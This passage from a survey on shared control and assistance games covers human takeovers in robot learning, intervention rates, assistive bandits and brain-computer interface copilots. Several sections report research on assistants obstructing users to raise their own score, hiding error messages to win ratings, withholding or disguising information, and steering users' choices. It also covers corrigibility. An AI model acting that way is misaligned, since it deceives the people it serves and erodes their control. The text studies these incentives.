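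From each takeover, the correction network learns to produce the difference between the trainer's action and the frozen policy's. It also receives penalties of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 for the last three steps before the takeover, starting with the most recent. Finishing the task earns 10 points, so the penalties can't outweigh success. In an easy version of a peg-insertion task, the robot reached 100% success after eight minutes. Without the penalties, it reached 92% after 30 minutes and still needed constant help. Without learning from the trainer's actions, it reached only 20%.

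Across five tasks, including threading a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in, 20 to 45 minutes of training with takeovers raised success rates from 28–70% to 88–100%. Recording 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes and gave success rates of 60–92%, so takeovers seem to make better use of the trainer's time, which goes to the situations the robot handles badly.

A trainer's own actions can be poor, however, especially on a complicated robot. *ROVE* (2026), on humanoid robots, treats takeovers as a mix of good and bad examples. *OHP-RL* (2026) uses takeovers as evidence of the person's preferences rather than as actions to copy. An attempt that succeeds after a takeover also includes the bad steps that led to it, and *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) argues that earlier methods wrongly credit those steps with the success.

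### Why takeovers can't supply a changing goal

A memory card fits into its slot the same way every time, so the right action depends only on what the robot can observe. Corrections from different attempts are therefore consistent, and the robot can learn the skill by combining them.

*SARI* (Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey, 2022) models a person's behaviour as $\pi_H(a_H \mid s, z)$, where $s$ is the state, $a_H$ is the person's action, and $z$ is the task they have in mind, which the robot can't see. A takeover records $s$ and $a_H$ but not $z$, so takeovers in the same state can disagree if the tasks differ.

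Suppose a trainer tried to teach the drone task this way, with four equally likely targets and an agent that gets no commands from the user. If the agent always faces the door, the trainer has to take over on three flights in four. The door gets labels of −1 and the other objects get +1, so the agent switches to another object, such as the red chair. The red chair is also wrong on three flights in four, so it now gets −1 while the door gets +1. More training moves the agent from one object to another, and the trainer still has to correct three flights in four.

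An agent that remembered the takeover could keep the camera on the right object for the rest of that flight. But the person would then be telling it the goal at run time, which is lasting shared control.

The driving agents avoided this problem because the simulator included directions to the destination in their observations, so the trainer only had to teach them how to drive. When users can state the goal at the start, a designer can likewise include it in the policy's observations, which makes the policy goal-conditioned.

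### What a falling intervention rate means

The *intervention rate* is the share of time or steps under a person's control. It fell to zero with HIL-SERL, and the researchers treat this as a sign that the policy can work by itself. Training-only shared control is meant to produce such a policy, so a falling rate is normally good.

A falling intervention rate can still mislead. HIL-SERL's operators are told to step in less as training goes on, so the rate falls partly because of that instruction. Takeovers also rescue attempts that would have failed, so the success rate during training overstates how good the policy is. In some systems, a model may do part of the correcting. In *UniIntervene* (2026), Deng, Gao and colleagues built a model that detects and corrects unproductive behaviour, which cut human interventions by 57% and raised average success by 8.6%. A follow-up, *UniIntervene++*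 (2026), counts only the steps that a human controls, so its intervention rate can fall because the model does more of the correcting, even if the policy is no better.

In *When To Seek Help* (2024), 20 people supervised a robot that collected objects and could ask for help. They interrupted it less when it took their trust into account in deciding when to ask. The surest way to check what a robot has learned is to remove the trainer and count successes, as the driving and robot-arm studies did.

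Nobody can run that check on a system whose user holds the goal. In lasting shared control, a falling intervention rate could mean that the assistant has become better at recognising what the user wants. It could also mean that the user is tired, has settled for whatever the assistant does, or has found that pushing the joystick makes no difference. Jonnavittula and colleagues describe how the last of these could happen with a robot arm whose model includes cups but not the fridge. Whenever the user steers towards the fridge, the arm treats the movement as a mistake and heads for a cup, and if the user gives up, the intervention rate falls.

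In the drone example, the trainer should need to correct three flights in four indefinitely. If corrections became much rarer while the targets stayed equally likely, the trainer must have stopped correcting some errors.

Even when users are still trying, the lowest intervention rate isn't necessarily the best. In the simulated tasks that Zhou and colleagues used, people were active 32% of the time when touching the controls gave them full control and 43% of the time when the robot's share of control depended on agreement, but the second arrangement succeeded more often. The robot alone had an intervention rate of zero and failed in most trials.

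### Sharing control to collect demonstrations

Shared control can also make it easier to record examples for training a standalone policy. In *Human-Agent Joint Learning for Efficient Robot Manipulation Skill Acquisition*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2024) had people operate a simulated robot hand by moving their own hands. People first record a few demonstrations unaided. A diffusion model trains on these, then helps record more by correcting the person's commands, as Yoneda and colleagues' assistant does. As the model improves with more data, the operator can raise its share of control from 0 towards 1, where it controls the robot hand alone.

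Ten people recorded demonstrations with and without help from shared control. In a task of picking up an object and putting it in a container, those who started without help recorded 176 successful demonstrations an hour, then 320 with help. Those who started with help recorded 324 an hour, then 120 without it. Policies trained on 10 unaided and 30 shared-control demonstrations succeeded alone in 76%, 78% and 89% of trials on three tasks, about the same as policies trained on 40 unaided demonstrations. The results on a physical robot were less clear. One type of policy opened a drawer in 12 of 20 trials after training on the mixed data, compared with 16 of 20 after training on unaided data.

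In *Incremental Learning for Robot Shared Autonomy* (Tao, Qiao and colleagues, 2024), the assistant also learns while people use it, but the user continues to share control. The system, ILSA, updates after every use, and its policy always takes the user's command as an input. If the command differs too much from the planned movement, the robot pauses briefly, then follows the command if the user persists.

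When a user takes over to correct a mistake, ILSA draws a straight line from where the arm was before the mistake to where the user left it, and learns from that path instead of the actual movement. For example, if the arm rises into a shelf and the user pushes it back down, copying the actual movement would teach the arm to go up and then down. Ten beginners used ILSA to pour cereal near a shelf that wasn't in the training data. Their average time fell from 92.1 seconds to 47.9 over a few attempts. Some of that improvement came from practice, but by the fourth attempt they were significantly faster than ten other people using a version that didn't learn.

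Whether the robot can eventually work without the person depends on what the person contributes. If they contribute skill, and the robot can observe everything else it needs, more training can replace them, although the robot may need them again if it meets an unfamiliar obstacle. If they choose the goal, training can make this easier but can't choose for them. SARI falls between these two cases. It learns tasks that a user repeats, such as opening the fridge. It recognises a learned task from the first few movements and finishes it, and it returns control when a task is unfamiliar. The user can stop steering partway through, but has to start the movement every time.

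Designers may have to decide early whether a robot will move on its own or be steered by a person. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stiffness Copilot*, study how firmly a robot arm should resist being pushed. They note that policies trained to set this stiffness for the robot's own movements can't be used directly when a person steers, because the settings may make the arm unstable on a different path.

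ILSA's network calculates an action without the user's command, but only as a training aid, and the robot never carries it out. Participants in the study had set tasks, so a well-trained version might have completed those alone. At home, someone would still have to choose the task, such as pouring cereal or putting away pills.

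## Users who adapt and assistants that influence them

A reward model learns from judgments that people have already made, which the finished policy cannot change. But users who stay in control keep changing as they learn how the controls work, find out what they like, and adjust their inputs to what the assistant just did. The assistant therefore infers the goal from behaviour that its own actions have shaped. If its reward depends on that behaviour, it may also get more reward by shaping it further.

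### Helping someone who is still learning what they like

The standard assistance game assumes that the user knows the goal from the start. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. In its example, a person tries out different layouts for a desk while a robot helps to organise it. If the robot treats each layout as a settled preference, it will learn the wrong preferences.

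A multi-armed bandit is a standard model of learning by trial and error, named after slot machines. It offers several options, called arms, and each pays out at random around its own fixed average. In the assistive version, each round has three steps:

1. The user suggests an arm, based on the payouts so far.
2. The robot pulls that arm or a different one.
3. The user sees which arm the robot pulled and what it paid. The robot never sees the payout.

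The team tries to minimise its *regret*, the reward it loses by not always pulling the best arm:

$$\sum_t (\mu^* - \mu_{a_t})$$

Here $\mu^*$ is the average payout of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ that of the arm pulled in round $t$.

If the user already knows the best arm and only slips occasionally, the robot can pull whichever arm the user has suggested most often, and its expected regret stays below a fixed limit however long the game lasts. The same rule can fail if the user is still learning which arm is best. Suppose somebody orders soup on the first day, finds it decent and keeps ordering it. The robot counts the orders and serves soup forever, although the person would have preferred the curry they never tried. Chan and colleagues prove that such a team can get stuck on the worse option, and that the robot can prevent this if the user most often suggests the arm with the best record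 so far. To do so, the robot tries every arm occasionally, but less and less often, and otherwise pulls the user's most frequent suggestion.

Their more surprising result is that someone who plays badly alone can be an excellent partner. A player who follows the rule *win-stay, lose-shift* repeats an arm after it pays and switches after it doesn't. Suppose one arm pays 80% of the time and the other pays 40%. The player leaves the good arm after 20% of pulls and the bad arm after 60%, and so spends a quarter of all rounds on the bad arm, however long the game lasts. But the robot can tell from each suggestion whether the last pull paid. By using the suggestions as reports instead of following them, it can play as well as if it had seen every payout. A more careful player, who might stick with a good arm after one bad result, does better alone but gives the robot less information.

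Chan and colleagues tested this in simulation with four arms and 50 rounds. With a trained robot, the win-stay, lose-shift player had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that the best strategy had without a robot. The table shows how much total reward the robot added or removed for each kind of user.

| How the user chooses | Robot has the right model of the user | Robot assumes the user already knows the best arm |
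|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Best record so far, with occasional random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Favours arms that might still turn out to be good | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Near-optimal learner | −0.71 | −1.50 |

In four of the five cases, a robot that ignored the user's learning was worse than no robot. (The near-optimal learner lost a little even with the right model because the robot's training was imperfect. A robot that simply copied this user's suggestions would have cost nothing.)

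Win-stay, lose-shift has less of an advantage when the user's choices take effect directly, because reporting a bad payout then means pulling another arm that may be worse. Chan and colleagues also tried a version in which the robot decides each round whether to act or to let the user act. The trained robot first pulled the arms evenly to give the user some experience, then watched what the user chose, and then kept pulling the arm that seemed best. A robot trained with a user who knew the best arm skipped the first stage.

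No people took part in the study. Chan's later review, *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*, describes the model as probably the simplest assistance game in which a person is learning about their own rewards. Chan now has mixed feelings about that simplicity, because the project began with a broader model and became much less interesting when it was narrowed to bandits. Hardly anyone in AI safety has built on the work, and Chan thinks assistance games were too hard to apply to large models. AssistanceZero is a partial counterexample, since it handled an enormous number of possible goals. But its simulated user could see the blueprint from the start, so nobody has yet shown that the approach works at that scale with a user who is still learning what they want.

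### A robot that tries to change the user's mind

A user can also have a clear goal that is a poor choice, such as steering a robot arm towards a bottle that is too heavy for it. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Zhu and colleagues designed a robot that tries to lead such a user to a better goal but gives in if the user insists.

Their model describes each user by an *adaptability* $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. When the user sees the robot heading for a different goal, they switch to that goal with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise keep their own. The robot estimates both $\alpha$ and the user's current goal during the task. If the robot moves right and the user keeps pushing left, low values of $\alpha$ become more likely.

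Two people carrying a table have to take account of each other, because they get nowhere if they pull in opposite directions. In this kind of shared control, the joystick doesn't physically move anything, so a robot arm rewarded only for the task could ignore it completely. Nikolaidis and colleagues therefore added a penalty for disagreement. The robot received 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other, and it lost 0.32 points for each step in which it clearly pursued a different goal from the user's. After four such steps it has lost 1.28 points, more than the one extra point for the better bottle, so resisting is worthwhile only if the user is likely to switch soon.

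In an experiment with 51 people, each participant chose which of two bottles the robot should pick up first. The researchers then set the robot's scoring to favour the other bottle. One group's robot always went for the higher-scoring bottle, another's always followed the user, and the third group's used the new adaptive method. Each person did the task three times. By the last attempt, nine of the 16 people with the adaptive robot were steering towards the higher-scoring bottle. Only two of the 17 people whose robot followed them ever switched. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the one that always went for the higher-scoring bottle, and not significantly less than the one that always followed the user.

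The researchers were imitating a situation in which the robot knows something the user doesn't, and no bottle was inherently better. The experiment therefore shows that a robot can change people's choices without a clear loss of trust, but not that the change is good for them. If the robot's scores were wrong, the same method would push people just as hard towards the worse bottle.

### What it means to let go of the joystick

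Users also change how they signal once they can see what the robot has inferred. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) had ten people guide a robot arm to an object, with and without a screen showing the probability the robot gave to each possible goal. In both conditions, the robot used the inference method from Javdani's feeding experiment. With the screen, people gave fewer inputs, and the 25 respondents to an online survey were more willing to let the robot continue by itself.

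An inference rule that suits users without a screen can therefore misread users who have one. Someone who can see that the robot is 80% sure they want the fork has little reason to touch the joystick if that's correct. When they do touch it, the robot has probably got something wrong.

Hoegerman and colleagues built this into the user model. In the usual model, an input $a$ has a cost with two parts, the change in distance to the goal $\theta$ and the effort of making the input. The new model multiplies the effort by the robot's displayed belief $b(\theta)$:

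$$Q(s,a,\theta) = \text{dist}(s+a,\theta) - \text{dist}(s,\theta) + b(\theta)\,\lVert a \rVert$$

The new rule counts effort as most wasteful when the robot already has the right goal. Suppose the screen shows 80% for the fork and 20% for the spoon, and the user makes a push of size 1 that brings the arm equally close to both. The old rule leaves those probabilities unchanged, but the new rule, with the user's precision set to 1, lowers the fork's to about 69%, because someone who wanted the fork would probably have left the joystick alone. The robot also gradually takes a larger share of control while the user gives no input.

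Twelve people then did three kitchen tasks with the new rule, with the old rule and a screen, and with the old rule alone. With the new rule, they gave significantly fewer inputs in all three tasks and felt more in control. But the new rule depends on people reading the screen. A user who lets go because they are tired or looking elsewhere gives the same signal as one who agrees.

### A guarantee for two learners

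When a user and an assistant both keep adapting, each is trying to learn from a partner whose behaviour keeps changing. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that they can still reach a reasonable understanding. In each round of their game, the user has a preference and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds, and both receive the same reward. They start without an agreed language, so they have to work out what each action means.

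The user could have a rule giving an action for each preference, and the assistant a rule giving a response to each action. With ten preferences, ten user actions and ten responses, there are $10^{10} \times 10^{10} = 10^{20}$ possible pairs of rules. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues compare the team's total reward with what the best fixed pair would have earned over the same rounds. Their algorithms, one for each player, run in a reasonable time and guarantee that the team's average reward eventually reaches at least a fraction

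$$1 - \frac{1}{e} \approx 0.63$$

of that best average. If the best pair would average 0.9 points a round, the guarantee is about 0.57.

No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction in every game, unless many problems that computer scientists believe to be hard have fast solutions. This limit applies to the worst case, so a particular team may do much better. The limit exists because finding the best pair of rules is hard, even for a central planner choosing for both players.

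The proof uses the fact that extra signals bring diminishing returns. An assistant's rule is a list of action–response pairs, and each day the user picks the most useful pair on the list. A new pair adds less when the user already has several good options. Efficient methods for problems of this kind can guarantee 63% of the best result.

The user's algorithm plans a good pair of rules and rarely changes the plan, while the assistant's algorithm learns a response to each action and adapts quickly when an action's meaning changes. Ignoring smaller terms, halving the average gap between the team's performance and its guarantee takes 16 times as many rounds, or four times as many if the players agree on a code beforehand. Real users don't follow such an algorithm, so the result shows what two cooperative learners could achieve but doesn't predict how well people will do.

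The guarantee also assumes that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game starts. Preferences may differ from round to round, but they can't depend on what the assistant does, so the guarantee doesn't cover an assistant that changes what its user wants. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that without this assumption, there are fundamental limits to learning.

### How an assistant can gain from the user's behaviour

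A user who is present affects what happens next, so an assistant can raise its score by changing what the user does. Whether this helps the user depends on what the score measures.

While trying to make PPO work in their Minecraft game, Laidlaw and colleagues found that giving the assistant credit only for its own blocks made the learning signal clearer. They warn that this "could be dangerous", because the assistant may gain by stopping the person from building and doing the building itself.

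Suppose a house needs 100 more blocks, and the user and assistant would place 50 each. If the assistant spends some of its time getting in the user's way, it can place 80 and the user places none. This lowers a score that counts everyone's blocks from 100 to 80 but raises a score that counts only the assistant's blocks from 50 to 80, so the assistant has a reason to obstruct the user only under the second score. Laidlaw and colleagues raise this possibility but don't report that it happened. A designer could easily create the same incentive by judging a coding assistant on the share of the code it writes.

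An assistant scored on the user's approval can raise its score by improving the work or by making the work look better than it is. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive, because the assistant's score depends on the true goal rather than on anyone's feedback.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the best assistant reveals its own failures. The assistant has to install CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips, on a machine that isn't keeping logs. The installation works half the time. The user can then run an experiment, which is worth 1 point if the installation worked and −2 if it failed, or do nothing for 0. Without a log, running the experiment is worth $0.5 - 1 = -0.5$ on average, so the user does nothing. If the assistant turns on the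 log first, the user runs the experiment only when the installation worked, and the average result is 0.5. Emmons and colleagues contrast this with earlier work on RLHF, which found that a system can get better ratings by hiding error messages.

They also prove that, in general, if the assistant knows nothing the user can't observe, at least one optimal pair of policies for the user and assistant never has the assistant withhold information. But assistants often know things their users don't, and users don't always choose well. Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant with exactly the user's goals may then have reasons to hide things from the user.

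### Hiding information for the user's benefit

They call this *observation interference*. An action interferes if another action would have the same effect on the world and on the immediate reward but leave the user with more information.

An assistant may interfere to pass on something it knows. Suppose a user asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant can see which ones work with the other software on the machine. If it can't send a message but can remove items from the list, it should remove the incompatible ones. If two of six versions are compatible, a user choosing at random succeeds a third of the time with the full list and always with the shorter one. A user who knows how the assistant filters the list also learns more from the shorter list than from the full one. The assistant doesn't need to interfere if it can tell the user what it knows, though Emmons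 and colleagues point out that real messages take time and people sometimes misunderstand them.

An assistant may also disguise a user's options to find out what the user wants. For example, a user might be choosing between two ordinary computers in a shared cluster, and the assistant will later have to choose for them between an ordinary computer and one with graphics chips. The assistant can make one of the two current machines appear to have graphics chips and watch which one the user picks. The user loses a little, because they can't see which ordinary machine suits them better, but the assistant learns a preference that matters more later. The assistant still has this incentive if it can send messages to the user, but not if both can communicate freely, because the user can then state the preference.

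The last reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose a user must choose between two settings for a command. One is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7 points, with equal probability. A long manual gives the exact values, while a short summary identifies only the better setting. The user follows the model of noisy choice used for inferring goals, with a precision of 1, so they make more mistakes when the options are close in value. With the summary, the better setting is worth 4 points on average and the user picks it 98% of the time, for an average of 3.93. With the manual, the user picks correctly only 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and the overall average falls to 3.86. The assistant therefore does slightly better by withholding the manual.

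Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products, where the assistant could have private information about some of them and could hide any of the five. When it had no private information, hiding products only lowered the score. The more private information it had, the more it gained by hiding products. When the user chose almost at random, the best policy was to hide four of the five products, so the assistant in effect made the choice.

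They avoid calling any of this deception, because a user who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs about the world, though with more uncertainty. Few people know their assistant's policy that well. Someone who takes the disguised computer at face value believes something false, even though the assistant has good intentions.

Laidlaw's claim and Emmons's results are compatible, since they concern different incentives. Scoring an assistant on the true goal removes its reason to make bad work look good, but the assistant still has a reason to control what the user sees whenever this leads to better results. How often that happens depends on how accurately the assistant models the user. An assistant that underestimates its user will hide too much. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could tell users when the system is withholding something and let them override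 that choice.

Scoring an assistant on the true goal is also easier in simulation than with real users, because the Minecraft simulator stores the blueprint and there is no such record of what a real person wants. If a designer uses users' ratings instead, the assistant again has an incentive to win good ratings by misleading people.

### Correcting a robot in one move

An assistant that influences its user is less worrying if it is *corrigible*, meaning that people can correct it. In an assistance game, this partly means that the user can change the assistant's estimate of the goal. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) show in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* that an ordinary goal-inferring robot can fail to meet this condition in a very simple game.

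A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the tall one needs one at the side and one on top. The person places a block, then the robot places the last one.

The robot assumes that the person builds as if working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape must place a block at the side. Someone who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so they choose the side half the time. If $b$ is the robot's initial probability for the wide shape, then after a block at the side it becomes

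$$b' = \frac{b}{b + \tfrac12(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

Suppose $b$, the robot's probability that the person wants the wide shape, starts at 20%. The person does want the wide shape and places a block at the side. This raises $b$ only to a third, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot becomes certain that they want the tall shape and completes it by putting the last block at the side. Either first move leads to the tall shape whenever $b$ starts below a third, and assuming a more careful builder doesn't help.

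In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's solution, the robot assumes that the person knows how an ordinary robot would respond. Suppose the ordinary robot usually takes the action it rates higher but sometimes makes mistakes, again with a precision of 1. Someone who wants the tall shape gets it 88% of the time by starting at the top, which leaves no uncertainty about the goal, but only 66% of the time by starting at the side. A person who understands this will always start at the top if they want the tall shape. A block at the side therefore means they want the wide shape, and the new robot completes it, whatever probability it started with.

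They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best pair of strategies for the whole game if every goal has its own distinguishing action and using that action doesn't leave the person worse off. The robot can check these conditions and find its strategy about as quickly as if it already knew the goal. The building game meets both conditions, but many tasks won't, particularly those with more goals than available actions.

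Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method by calculation, without human users, and it relies on users signalling in the expected way. Suppose instead that people build as if alone, and that 20% want the wide shape. The ordinary robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The new robot is right for everyone who wants the wide shape, but for only the half of the others who start at the top, so it is right 60% of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier doubts of this kind, but reply that their robot responds more strongly to what people do, so people have more control over the result. A user who gets the wrong shape from the new robot can learn to start at the top next time, whereas a user who wants the wide shape cannot get it from the ordinary robot, whatever they do.

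### What training in the game can't ensure

These results describe the best strategy for a game. Rohin Shah, who made the case for assistance over reward learning, has objected that training a large neural network in such a game may not produce that strategy. Training searches for a program that scores well. For the safety argument to work, that program must itself keep track of what people might want and use their behaviour to narrow it down. But training only tests behaviour on the training examples, and many programs could behave identically on those, including some that don't reason about human wishes at all.

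When a player broke one block of a wall that was too high, the Minecraft assistant removed the rest. One program could do this by updating its probabilities for the whole blueprint, and another by learning to break the neighbours of any block the player breaks. If every correction during training concerned the height of a wall, both would score the same. But if a player broke a single block to make a window, the first program might wait for more evidence, while the second would knock down the wall.

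Shah thinks assistance games would be more promising if advanced AI relied on explicit planning or search. AssistanceZero is the best reply so far because it partly works this way, using a search that scores actions with explicit predictions of the goal. During the search, the assistant's uncertainty about the house is represented by numbers that affect its actions and that people can inspect.

The reply is weaker if Laidlaw and colleagues' assistant runs with its search switched off. It performed just as well this way, with the network choosing actions directly, but nothing in the design then forces its actions to depend on the goal predictions, so Shah's objection applies in full. Keeping the search on restores the connection but takes more computation. Even then, the predictions come from a trained network and may be confidently wrong about a house unlike any in its training data.

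## Measuring success when the user is part of the system

Researchers can score a standalone policy simply by running it many times and averaging the total reward from each run, which estimates the policy's expected return. If the reward measures the right thing and the tests resemble real use, the policy with the higher average is the better one.

An assistant has no return of its own because its score depends on who is using it, and the pair's score doesn't show how much each contributed. Researchers therefore need to test at least the user alone, the assistant alone, and both together. If the pair does better than the user alone, the assistant is helping. If the pair also does better than the assistant alone, the user is contributing too.

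In simulated trials run by Zhou and colleagues, the best combination of person and robot policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 44% for people alone and 8.3% for the policy alone. The policy alone was faster, averaging 13.3 seconds compared with 20.3 for the best combination, but these averages cover only successful trials, and the policy alone had very few of those.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) uses *synergy* to mean that a human–AI pair does better than either member could alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. According to MIT Sloan, combinations did best at creating content and on tasks where people outperformed the AI. A goal that only the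 user knows should give them that kind of advantage, but a test will show it only if the goal varies.

### An assistant that ignores its user

Suppose a robot arm can fetch a cup or a bottle, and experimenters ask people to get the cup in 90 trials and the bottle in 10. These invented results show the number of successes.

| Condition | Cup (90 trials) | Bottle (10 trials) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
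| User alone | 45 | 5 | 50% |
| User and assistant | 90 | 0 | 90% |
| Assistant alone | 90 | 0 | 90% |

The assistant fetches the cup whatever the user does. Without the last row, it would seem to have raised success from 50% to 90%. The problem would also show if users asked for the two objects equally often, because the user and assistant together would then succeed only half the time, no more often than the user alone.

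Testing an assistant without any user input can be misleading. This arm might wait for the first touch of the joystick and then head for the cup whichever way the user pushes. With no input it would stand still and score zero, so the user would seem essential. Researchers can avoid this mistake by replacing the user's input with random noise, or with input recorded while someone was steering towards the other object. If the arm still fetches the cup, it is ignoring the user's steering.

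Something similar happened with systems that turn brain activity into text using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that models could do about as well on pure noise as on real recordings. Earlier studies had not made this comparison. Many had also tested their models with *teacher forcing*, which gives the model the correct previous words each time it predicts the next one. A language model that receives "The film won an Academy" can predict "Award" without any brain signal.

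*Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?* (2026) repeated the comparison with eight models on the field's standard benchmark. Scores with real EEG were statistically indistinguishable from scores with noise. On a new benchmark without teacher forcing, the scores collapsed when noise replaced the EEG, so it can detect whether a model uses the signal. *Escaping the BLEU Trap* (2026) reports that one older model got exactly the same scores with noise as with brain signals. *A Survey on Bridging EEG Signals and Generative AI* (2025) lists the noise test among recommended practices. For someone who can't speak, a fluent system that fails this test could be worse than none, because listeners would mistake its sentences for the person's own.

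### The UCLA brain-computer interface

A University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) study, *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), used EEG to control movement instead of text. Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues had four people use an EEG cap to move a cursor and a robot arm. One was paralysed from the waist down, and the other three had no motor impairments.

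In the decoder, a neural network learns to recognise which movement the person is making or attempting, such as moving the left leg. A Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements, then helps turn the network's output into a steady direction and speed.

EEG also picks up eye movements, so a decoder could rely on where the person is looking instead of on brain activity. To prevent this, the researchers showed prompts such as "Left Leg" at one of eight positions on the screen, chosen independently of the movement. A decoder that relied on eye position would then do badly in training. When they tried to recover the prompt's position from the network's internal features, they did no better than chance.

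Each task had its own assistant. For the cursor, the researchers trained a neural network for 1.2 million steps with PPO, the method that had failed in the Minecraft experiment. For the arm, a camera located four blocks on a table and four crosses marking where they could go. When the user steered the arm to within 2.54 cm of a block or an empty cross, the assistant picked up the block or put down the one the arm was holding.

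In the cursor task, people had to reach one of eight targets and hold the cursor there for half a second. The paralysed participant's target hit rate was 3.9 times as high with the assistant as without it. The other participants' performance improved 2.1-fold, according to Scimex's *AI could help brain-computer interfaces assist people with paralysis*. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025), the engineering school's own account, reports that the paralysed participant also moved all four blocks to their assigned places in about six and a half minutes with assistance, but couldn't complete the task without it.

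The researchers also tested a shorter task, moving one block to one cross.

| Participant | Trials in each condition | Successes unaided | Successes with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paralysed participant | 32 | 0 | 10 |
| First unimpaired participant | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Second unimpaired participant | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| Third unimpaired participant | 32 | 12 | 30 |

The study's supplementary material reports no run with the assistant alone but, judging from the set-up, the arm would have stayed where it was without the brain signal. The assistant acted only within 2.54 cm of a block, and the arm started about 38 cm from the nearest one.

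If the input had been noise, the arm might have wandered into a block and later into a cross. There are 16 ways to pair a block with a cross, so if the experimenters chose among them evenly, an arm with no information about the choice would succeed at most one time in 16, or about twice in 32 trials. The paralysed participant succeeded ten times, so the brain signal must have contributed a good deal. The same reasoning applies to a robot that handled every block perfectly but selected where to put them without the user's input. In the four-block task, it would match all the blocks to the right crosses only one time in 24.

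The cursor result is harder to interpret. The published rules mention two ways for a trial to end: holding the cursor on the correct target or running out of time after 24 seconds. Under those rules, an assistant could ignore the user and visit all eight targets. The eight holds would take four seconds, leaving 20 seconds to move between targets. The assistant probably didn't do this, since following the user's signal is faster, but a higher hit rate doesn't rule it out. Running the assistant with noise in place of the user's signal would show whether it did.

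The 3.9-fold gain also comes from someone whose signals the decoder could read. Lee and colleagues evaluated two other people with paraplegia for one day each, but couldn't decode their attempted leg movements well enough to continue. Other movements might have been easier to decode. Eduardo Fernández, a bioengineer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025), calls the study a preliminary proof of concept and notes that its tasks weren't designed to resemble daily life.

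### Reading the goal once

The UCLA participants had to steer throughout each movement. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads the goal from the brain once and leaves the rest to a robot policy. The brain activity was recorded from electrodes implanted in monkeys, which gives much clearer signals than EEG. A neural network turns a short stretch of this activity into a set of numbers that represents a direction. The policy uses these numbers and camera images to make a simulated arm reach for one of three cubes.

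Li and colleagues designed the task so that the arm couldn't infer the target from the scene. They demonstrated the same arrangement of cubes three times, with a different target each time. They then replaced the brain signal with one for another direction and changed nothing else.

With the original signals, the arm approached the right cube in all 30 main test scenes and lifted it in 27. With the replacement signals, it never lifted the original target. In 14 scenes the new signal pointed at an empty part of the table. In the other 16 it pointed at a different cube, and the arm lifted that cube in 13 scenes and nothing in three. These results are much stronger evidence that the signal controls the choice than a high success rate would be.

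Scoring the choice of target separately from the grasp was also useful. Across 132 scenes, the arm completed 81% of grasps when it received the full set of numbers and 69% when it received only a label for the direction. In the 30 main scenes, it chose the right cube every time with either input, so the difference in those scenes came entirely from how well it grasped the cube.

The result suggests that better decoding could turn some brain-controlled robots into goal-conditioned policies that don't need the user to steer. But the animals weren't controlling the arm, since their recordings came from earlier reaching experiments. The system also can't change its goal during a grasp, so if it decodes the wrong goal, the arm will move smoothly to the wrong cube. A UCLA participant can try to steer the arm back if it drifts towards the wrong block. Li and colleagues leave revising the goal and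 testing with people in control to future work.

### Effort, workload and agency

Two systems with the same success rate can require very different amounts of work from their users. The simplest way to measure this is to count the human actions saved. Laidlaw and colleagues counted the blocks that people placed and broke, and wheelchair researchers count joystick movements. *CoNav Chair* (2025) compared a wheelchair under manual, autonomous and shared control. Shared control needed far fewer joystick adjustments than manual control and led to significantly fewer collisions than autonomous driving. It did not lead to significantly fewer collisions than manual driving, so its clear advantage over manual driving was that it took less work.

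An action count leaves out how hard each action was, and it can fall because people have given up, as intervention rates can. Researchers usually add questionnaires:

- The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) measures *workload*. People rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, each from 0 to 100. In the version that most of these studies use, the score is the average of the six. Ratings of 60, 20, 40, 30, 50 and 40 give a workload of 40.
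- The System Usability Scale (SUS) has ten statements, half of them positive and half negative, which people rate from 1 to 5. The scoring reverses the negative ones and scales the total to 100. Someone who answers 3 to everything gives the system 50.
- The Sense of Agency Rating Scale measures *sense of agency*, the feeling of being the author of what happens. It produces separate scores for feeling in control and feeling helpless.

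For *preference*, researchers let people try every arrangement and then ask them to rank them or say which they would choose.

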